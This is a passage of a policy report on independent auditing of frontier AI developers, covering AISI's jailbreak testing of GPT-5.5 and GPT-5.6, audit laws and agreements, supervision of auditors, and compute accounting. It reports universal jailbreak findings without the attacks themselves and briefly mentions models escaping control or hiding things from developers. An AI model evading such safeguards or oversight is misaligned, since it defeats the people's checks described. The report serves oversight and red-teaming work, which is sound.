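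OpenAI released the model anyway. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators. OpenAI did report that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by outside testers. But those campaigns used their own attacks, so this does not show that AISI's attack had stopped working. Hashim accepts that the updated safeguards may have been sound, and that monitoring and banning accounts gave further protection.

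This case also shows how much the study's results could depend on judgement. OpenAI publicly linked its updates to AISI's finding but did not say what it had changed. Researchers might disagree about whether "several updates" is a specific mitigation or too vague to count.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several further rounds of testing, this time with AISI able to read the reasoning of the program that monitors for misuse. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and these did not seem to make the model any worse at hacking. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones. OpenAI therefore responded to each finding without removing the underlying weakness. Four private testing organisations also attacked GPT-5.6, and OpenAI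 says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but does not say how many there were.

OpenAI published clearer before-and-after figures for a jailbreak that its own automated search had found. With this jailbreak, the model completed 83 percent of a set of hacking tasks when blocking was switched off, 10 percent with the original safeguards on, and none after further changes. However, OpenAI designed the attack, the fix and the test, and the zero applies only to that jailbreak. The same figures for AISI's jailbreaks, measured by AISI, would be much stronger evidence.

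### Duties to respond, correct, verify and follow up

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal arrangements like those in these industries could make AI companies respond more consistently to evaluators' findings. The arrangements would cover access, the company's response, the correction, its verification and later follow-up.

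An AI evaluator working under a voluntary agreement usually cannot force a company to fix the problems it finds. Financial and aviation regulators already enforce a duty to fix problems, through the PCAOB's deadline for audit firms and the FAA's binding repair orders.

A regulator can issue a binding order that requires an inadequate fix, as the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash. Rules that require companies to fix faults should therefore also require a test of whether the fix works.

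The GPT-5.5 jailbreak can show how the full sequence might run at an AI developer. The deadline in the table is only an illustration.

| Duty | What it could require | What happened with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Within five working days, OpenAI accepts the finding or disputes it with reasons, and says how it will limit the danger in the meantime | OpenAI changed its safeguards, but published no timetable or interim plan |
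| Correct | OpenAI changes the safeguards and records which version contains each change | OpenAI reported several updates without describing them |
| Verify | AISI receives the exact version that OpenAI plans to release, repeats its attack and looks for new ones | A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version |
| Follow up | AISI tests again after major changes, and the public learns whether the finding is resolved | AISI tested GPT-5.6 and found more universal jailbreaks |

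Verification would have to cover new attacks as well as the old one. Suppose AISI repeated its jailbreak in 300 independent trials and none succeeded. By the 3/*n* rule, it could be 95 percent confident that this attack now worked less than 1 percent of the time. But if its experts could find another universal jailbreak in five hours, a determined attacker would face almost the same obstacle as before. AISI could report the old attack's success rate and the time its experts needed to find a new one.

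Companies would probably object most to waiting for verification before they release a model. A configuration problem might take a day to fix, but a redesign like Anthropic's could take much longer, and a short deadline could encourage a company to block one jailbreak instead of the whole class. An interim restriction would reduce this conflict between a quick release and a thorough fix. OpenAI already reserves some of its models' cybersecurity abilities for vetted users, so it could have released GPT-5.5 with tighter limits on hacking requests for everyone else until AISI confirmed the fix. Ordinary users could have used the rest of the model, though some legitimate security researchers would have had to apply for access or wait.

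Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend a period for fixing each problem and later assess whether the developer has done enough. They prefer detailed public reports, which help readers judge whether the planned changes are adequate. For a jailbreak, technical details could stay confidential while the public record gave the type of fault, the date of the fix and whether the evaluator had confirmed the fix. The record would also need to include disputes, because evaluators can be wrong. If OpenAI rejected a finding and AISI stood by it, readers could then compare their reasons.

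## What audits do laws and agreements require?

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this, from January 2028. The European Union asks for outside tests of the most powerful models through a voluntary code of practice, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of very large online platforms. New York City has enforced a law on audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, long enough to show how companies respond to an audit requirement.

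| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | Digital Services Act | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Companies that signed the code and have a model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated, with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Employers and agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion |
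| What outsiders examine | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | The model's systemic risks | Compliance with the DSA, including risk management | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
| How often | Yearly | During the risk assessment of each model, with two exceptions | Yearly | Within the year before the tool's use |
| Qualifications | Competence in frontier AI safety, and no financial interest on either side | Expertise in the risk, skill in testing models, and good information security | Proven expertise, and limits on other work for the company | No role in making or using the tool, and no financial interest |
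| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | Adequate access, information, time and resources | All relevant data and premises | No specific right |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Reports to the EU's AI Office, and public summaries where necessary | A report within three months, minus confidential parts | A summary on the employer's website |
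| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover | $500, then $1,500 for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | August 2023 for the first platforms | Enforcement from July 2023 |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, 2026, *IL SB0315*).

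The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing this risk. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

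According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the rules. An auditor could, for example, compare the company's incident logs with the dates on its reports to the state. The report must also name the staff who did the audit and describe their methods and conflicts of interest.

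This audit checks whether the developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate, and the report need not include any test of the model. A developer could pass by following a weak framework that covers the required subjects.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act, but may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack experience of formal audits. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Frontier AI has no such standards yet, so the first auditors will have to decide which rules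 from financial auditing to adapt.

The law firm Latham & Watkins writes that the developer sends a redacted copy of the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, while the law firm Cooley mentions no redactions in that copy. If Latham & Watkins is right, officials may have to ask for the passages most likely to reveal a violation. Those passages should still exist, because the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

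Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. That is close to the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at the second of their assurance levels, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. An honest audit also adds to the developer's legal risk, and Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators".

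California already has a law on frontier models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but neither requires an audit.

### California and Virginia regulate the auditors

California passed two more laws in 2026, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, which deal with auditors but don't require developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the same day, CIO Dive reports. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) dates the final enactment of Senate Bill 813 to 9 September.

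Under SB 813, AI developers can choose to have their systems and models assessed by outside bodies called "independent verification organisations". According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, it takes effect on 1 January and will set requirements for these organisations' expertise and methods. The state's Government Operations Agency first has to bring together working groups to write the standards.

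AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. This could make it easier to exclude auditors with serious conflicts of interest, but a firm might try to avoid registration by calling its audits evaluations. The two laws could prepare the market for a later mandate, since Illinois developers will need auditors by 2028 and Illinois has no licensing system.

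Virginia's House Bill 797 requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how an agency could license independent verification organisations, and to recommend legislation. The bill places no duty on any developer or auditor. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that has advised lawmakers on these subjects, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

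### Federal bills that could replace the state laws

Congress could override Illinois's audit requirement before the audits begin. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day and lists no later action.

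According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets and mentions no three-year limit. The effect on California's newer laws is less clear, because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 regulates auditors.

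The bill would replace the Illinois audit with a federal one that is stricter in some respects. Large developers would need a compliance audit every year. The bill defines them as companies with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending over that period would need a federal audit, while Illinois would exempt it. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

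The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. Its staff could see unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and whether it followed its own rules. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

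The bill's weak point is the standard that verifiers would apply, which defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about how much medical research would justify a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. Regulators would have 180 days to write rules on developers' frameworks and verifier licensing, and could make this test more precise.

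Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Illinois has also prepared for federal action through SB 315, which lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state's emergency management agency has designated as substantially equivalent.

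### The White House accord and government testing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers of control. Developers are to watch for risks and maintain internal controls, and their own teams are to deal with the problems they identify. Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response.

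The board committee is a useful addition because it gives an evaluator someone to approach if managers dismiss a finding. But the accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms. The accord also leaves open who counts as a qualified or independent auditor, so it would not clearly rule out Desai's example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them, an arrangement few financial regulators would accept.

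Governments also test models under separate, voluntary arrangements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Government testers mostly look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in a particular model. They do not check whether the company's board met or its staff followed its safety framework, which an auditor under the accord might do. They do not depend on the developer for fees, but they need its permission to test.

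In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish it. According to Semafor, the framework was expected to resemble the tests already under way, and companies that had not been briefed could find it hard to decide whether to take part. If the terms stay private, customers will also be unable to tell what a review involved. Neither the accord nor the reviews give outsiders the power to compel an audit.

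### The EU code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff (Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter). Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

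A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full risk assessment. For example, a developer might release a smaller version of an assessed chatbot that scores no higher on any relevant test of dangerous abilities. Repeating every outside test might then reveal very little. But the developer makes this comparison itself, so if its tests miss some of the smaller model's abilities, no outside evaluator will catch the error.

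The second exception applies if the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible in a market with so few evaluators, but it also means that developers can go without an evaluator when there is a shortage. A company could make the shortage worse by demanding unusually strict security arrangements.

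Even a full evaluation under Appendix 3.5 is narrower than an audit of the company. The evaluators study the model's systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control, and need not check who approved the release. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can fill some of this gap. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. For models released before August 2025, the duties apply only from August 2027. These powers are much stronger than anything in the White House accord, but they do not guarantee that anyone will examine a developer every year.

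### Chatbots under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires a yearly audit, and it covers some generative AI. If a designated platform or search engine includes an AI feature, the company has to manage the feature's risks along with those of the rest of the service. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X, a designated platform, had properly assessed the risks of its Grok chatbot. The same duties apply to AI-written answers in Google Search.

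A stand-alone chatbot is different, because the DSA was written for services that share users' content or search the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. But the audit requirement applies only after the Commission designates a service, and it had not designated ChatGPT by the start of 2026. Most of the extra duties begin four months after designation.

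A DSA audit would also leave out much of what frontier auditors look for. The auditor checks how the company manages risks such as illegal content and harm to children on a service used in the EU. The audit would not cover an unreleased model that the developer runs internally.

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The law sets no passing score, so it allows employers to keep using a tool that performs badly, though the figures might help a rejected candidate sue under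 other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit results from 18 employers, or 4.6 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and do not have to explain the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posted no audit broke the law or was not covered by it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The share of covered employers that posted an audit could be anywhere from 4.6 percent, if all 391 used tools that the law covers, to 100 percent, if only those 18 did.

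The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These are only potential violations, but the difference suggests that the department missed many real ones. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

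Employers could avoid the audit duty because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. An employer that weighs the score equally with an interview is exempt, even if the score decides many close cases. Outsiders can't easily check how managers weigh the two.

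The law also did not create a register of employers that use such tools, so the city had no list to check for missing audits. Complaints were a poor substitute because a candidate who never received a notice would probably not know that a program had rejected them. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, so a year of illegal use could cost an employer up to $546,500 for one tool. But an employer that expects nobody to investigate may think it riskier to publish evidence of bias than to publish nothing.

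The DSA had a different result. The Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated, which makes a missing report easy to notice, and their first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Large fines and the companies' size probably helped too, so the comparison cannot isolate the list's effect.

Illinois's law is closer to the DSA in this respect, because training compute and revenue determine who is covered, and a developer cannot avoid coverage by claiming that people make the final decisions. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also file yearly disclosure statements, which will give the state a list of companies that must be audited a year later. Developers will still calculate their own training compute, and one that trains a highly capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may not need an audit. Illinois will need staff who can recognise a poor audit, and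 New York City's experience suggests that the state should not assume it will have them.

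## What would a mature auditing system need?

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire auditors, but the requirement does not ensure that the auditors are competent or that their conclusions are still true a month later. The table shows what else a mature system would need and how much of it existed in December 2026.

| Component | What exists | What is missing | Who could supply it | What it depends on |
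|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of auditors | Voluntary standards, and new California laws on auditors | A body that inspects frontier audits and can stop a poor auditor from working | Legislatures, through a specialised non-profit or agency | Agreed criteria, and finished audits to inspect |
| Trained auditors | A few hundred specialists | A recognised qualification, and enough people to audit every frontier developer | Evaluators, accounting and security firms, universities | Steady demand and competitive pay |
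| Up-to-date conclusions | Occasional tests, mostly around major releases | Agreed rules on which changes cancel a conclusion | Auditors and developers, in their contracts | Advance notice of changes, and automated monitoring |
| Help from outside researchers | Some companies' promises of legal protection, and many separate reporting forms | Protection at every developer, and a shared route for reports | Developers first, then legislatures | Companies that act on the reports |
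| Detection of deception by the developer | Small experiments | A reliable account of how the developer uses its computing power | Developers, governments and philanthropists | Cheaper cryptography and secure hardware |

### Who would check the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards for frontier audits, subject to final government approval. It would also accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. A non-profit could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for experts. The United States already has similar bodies for securities (FINRA) and the electrical grid (NERC).

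An inspector needs a way to tell a good audit from a poor one without knowing the right answer. One way is to have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Suppose the first auditor concluded that a chatbot's safeguards were strong, but the second finds a jailbreak within an hour. The inspector could then check the first auditor's notes to see whether it skipped a standard attack. Repeating many audits would also show how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Agreement would be only weak evidence of quality, because both auditors could miss the same flaw.

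Accreditation could have tiers. Under the proposal, a basic qualification would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or information security. Endorsements might also make it more practical to discipline auditors. If only a handful of firms can audit a frontier developer, a supervisor may hesitate to close one of them. It could instead withdraw the biosecurity endorsement from a firm that mishandled a biosecurity test and let the firm continue its other work.

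A supervisor could also settle questions about conflicts of interest that voluntary standards leave open. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid such a competitor from controlling them. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some rules from finance would need adjusting. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees as a threat to independence, but an AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each.

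The supervisor also needs protection against a takeover. In the United States, the SEC was able to replace almost the whole board of the PCAOB. To make this harder, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint and remove the supervisor's board members, and that many of the members come from outside both AI and auditing. An international board would take longer to set up, so a national body would probably have to come first.

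The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Its fee scheme would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. California has gone further by creating a new registry in law, with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier proposal describes a state commission that would also have set procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. The new registry will need a similar power, or it will do little more than list firms.

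Until there is a body to supervise auditors, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to pay for public reviews of audit quality at least every three months. The reviews could embarrass a careless auditor but could not stop it from doing audits.

### Where would the auditors come from?

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. For a frontier developer, the team would need specialists in training data, reinforcement learning, filters, computing hardware and security, among others. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

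Few organisations have all these skills. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect a lead auditor to hire specialist firms and take responsibility for the whole audit. The lead auditor would need to see every specialist's findings. Otherwise, a security firm might wrongly assume that someone else had tested the filters.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. These figures are approximate, and some of the organisations may have grown since.

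By a rough calculation, annual audits could take up a large share of this workforce, which also has to develop new tests and publish research. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic covered one question and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. If a full audit covered 20 questions of that size, annual audits of ten developers would take about 100 person-years each year.

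Universities are an obvious place to recruit auditors, because many graduate students and postdoctoral researchers already have the technical skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest training them in audit methods and paying them to work on audits during their studies. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under a qualified lead, as trainees do in other professions. Former employees of a developer could also contribute specialist knowledge without leading the audit. Some students will want jobs at the companies they audit, so they would need the same disclosure rules and waiting periods as other auditors. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

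Product testing shows that demand can create a workforce. Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, puts its safety mark on 22 billion products a year, and start-ups regularly open laboratories for unusual products. But this industry took many decades to grow, and legal requirements were often needed to make every manufacturer participate. Illinois's audits begin in about 13 months. If developers need more audits than qualified people can do, some auditors will be tempted to do them quickly and badly. The state could reduce this risk by checking how many auditors are available before the audit requirement takes effect.

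### How would a conclusion stay current?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. An audit's conclusion would lapse when a condition it depended on changed.

Suppose an auditor finishes a full audit on 15 January and publishes three conclusions. Managers follow the company's release rules (governance), the model gives little useful help with biological weapons even without safeguards (abilities), and the filters stop most hacking requests (safeguards). The year might then go like this:

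| Date | Event | Conclusions that lapse | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The developer releases a retrained model | Abilities and safeguards | Repeats both sets of tests |
| 20 May | Monitoring software detects an unannounced change of filter | Safeguards | Tests the new filter and checks whether managers broke the release rules |
| 12 July | A criminal uses the chatbot in a cyberattack | Safeguards | Investigates the attack and tests the fix |
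| 1 September | The developer lets the chatbot run code and use websites | Abilities and safeguards | Tests the model with its new tools |
| 15 January | A year has passed | Governance | Begins the next full audit |

With only a yearly audit, all three conclusions would hold for 47 days, or 13 percent of the year. Extra reviews would improve this considerably. If each took three weeks and began on the day of the event, the public would lack a valid conclusion on safeguards for 84 days. If the developer also gave the auditor the March and September versions three weeks before release, this would fall to 42 days. Early access is therefore worth requiring in the contract, even if it delays some releases.

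The monitoring software could be fairly simple. It might send the chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests every day. If the chatbot normally answers about 10 of them and one day answers 40, something has probably changed. But a developer that recognised the requests could block only those, so the auditor would have to vary them and send some from ordinary accounts. A tool called stampr-AI already looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its API. Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect other changes, such as a new filter or new hidden instructions to the model.

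Auditors and developers have not agreed on how large a change to a model should invalidate an audit's conclusion. If every small edit invalidated it, developers would often be waiting for reviews, and readers would start to ignore the warnings. A contract could start by listing changes that are easy to recognise, such as new training, new tools or a different filter. The supervisor could revise the list as it learned which changes had affected test results. It could also run a public website showing each company's lead auditor, the auditor's recent conclusions and any that had lapsed.

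### Protection for outside researchers

Auditors will miss some flaws that users and independent researchers find. These researchers often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards, and may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect research done in good faith under the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would keep the company from suspending the researcher's account. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

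Some companies have responded. A version of the proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that OpenAI extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API but made no explicit legal promise. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published standard terms that any organisation can use (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). The terms help only if AI developers adopt them. CyberScoop compares them with a US Justice Department policy, announced four years earlier, against charging good-faith security researchers with computer crimes. That policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

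Hired auditors face a different legal risk. A report that lowers the developer's share price could lead to a lawsuit they cannot afford, since they usually have far less money than the developer. They may therefore turn down work on the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors who follow accepted practice, but not so broadly that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. An auditor that reports a test it never ran, for example, should still be liable.

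Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. A 2025 paper led by Longpre found that people had no simple, compatible way to report flaws in AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built on that work in *FLARE-AI* (2026), comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on several companies' models had to report it to each company separately. Most forms asked for the model's name but not the other details developers need to reproduce a fault, such as the version and whether the person used the website or the API.

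FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form that sends one report to several developers, security organisations and incident databases. It has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. It also tells people what to do if they find material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, which could be a crime to attach as evidence. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave such guidance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop the form, which makes it more likely to suit the people who receive the reports. There is no evidence yet that it leads to faster repairs, and it does not oblige companies to respond.

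### Ruling out deception by the developer

An auditor can check every document and model a developer provides and still be deceived by what the developer leaves out. The omission may hide a small act with serious consequences, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence that nothing important is missing.

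Auditing the use of computing power is a promising way to find secret training runs, because training a large model takes a lot of it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 50 million for training audited models, 15 million for serving customers and 4 million for maintenance, which leaves 3 million unexplained. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing hours could have supported a secret training run of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for presumed systemic risk. But if the same amount went missing every month for a year, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, so an auditor has to add up small gaps over time.

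This calculation, called compute accounting, relies on honest labels. The developer could record secret training as customer service, or use chips that the auditor does not know about. It also says little about further training of an existing model, which can remove safeguards with very little computing. Brundage and colleagues recommend research on several ways to close these gaps:

- Proof-of-training methods would let a developer show how it had used its computing power to produce a model.
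- A cryptographic commitment would fix a digital fingerprint of a model, so that the developer could not secretly swap it for another.
- A data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction, could report what a data centre was doing without giving outsiders a way in.
- Rewards for whistleblowers could reveal chips or projects missing from the records.

The first three are not ready for routine use on frontier models. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in secure enclaves, but only with small models that were not in public use. Independent teams would also have to attack these tools, for example by trying to forge a proof or hide a training run, before anyone could rely on them. Whistleblower rewards and thorough background checks for auditors could start sooner, so Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to begin trials with methods like these.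 Even perfect records of computing would not reveal whether a model was hiding something from its own developer.

### Should auditors be private or public?

Governments could supervise private auditors, inspect developers themselves or divide the work.

| | Private auditors under public supervision | Direct government inspection | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Accredited firms and non-profits | Civil servants | Officials examine the gravest dangers, and accredited auditors do the rest |
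| Main advantage | Higher pay and a wider choice of methods | Legal power to demand access, and access to state secrets | Each side does the work that suits it |
| Main weakness | Auditors may try to please developers | Low pay and political pressure | Each side may assume the other has checked something |
| Closest precedent | Audits of US listed companies | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | EU product safety, where private bodies assess risky products and officials make spot checks |

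In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine other industries. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need gray-box or white-box access, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could have serious consequences. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance, security and black-box tests. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

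Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that could do the audits, prefer an industry of private auditors, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries. Their own staffing figures weaken the salary argument, since the UK's AI Security Institute had more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research had employees in total. The institute's US counterpart, CAISI, had far fewer resources, so a lack of political will may be as much of an obstacle as pay.

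Political control is a harder problem. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It therefore wants private auditors to do the testing and a federal body to oversee them. This arrangement protects individual audits better than the system as a whole, because a government that wanted lenient results could pressure the overseer instead.

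A mix of public and private auditors seems best for the most capable models. Officials may know things about nerve agents or foreign hackers that they cannot share with a private firm, while accountants and security firms already know how to check records and controls. The European think tank interface wants the EU to fund a market for private assessments while governments build up their own capacity to test models. The law could address gaps between public and private audits by naming one lead auditor for each developer and requiring that auditor to list anything nobody had examined. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to host several evaluation organisations and encourage them to disclose where their conclusions differ. A public institute and a private auditor could also disclose their differences, so that neither could quietly soften a finding.

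California may try something like this. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Governor Newsom had asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the group's report, which came out on 18 November. The report recommends that the state set minimum standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If they became law, these recommendations would give an auditor's warning much more force than it has now.

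### Could more auditing do harm?

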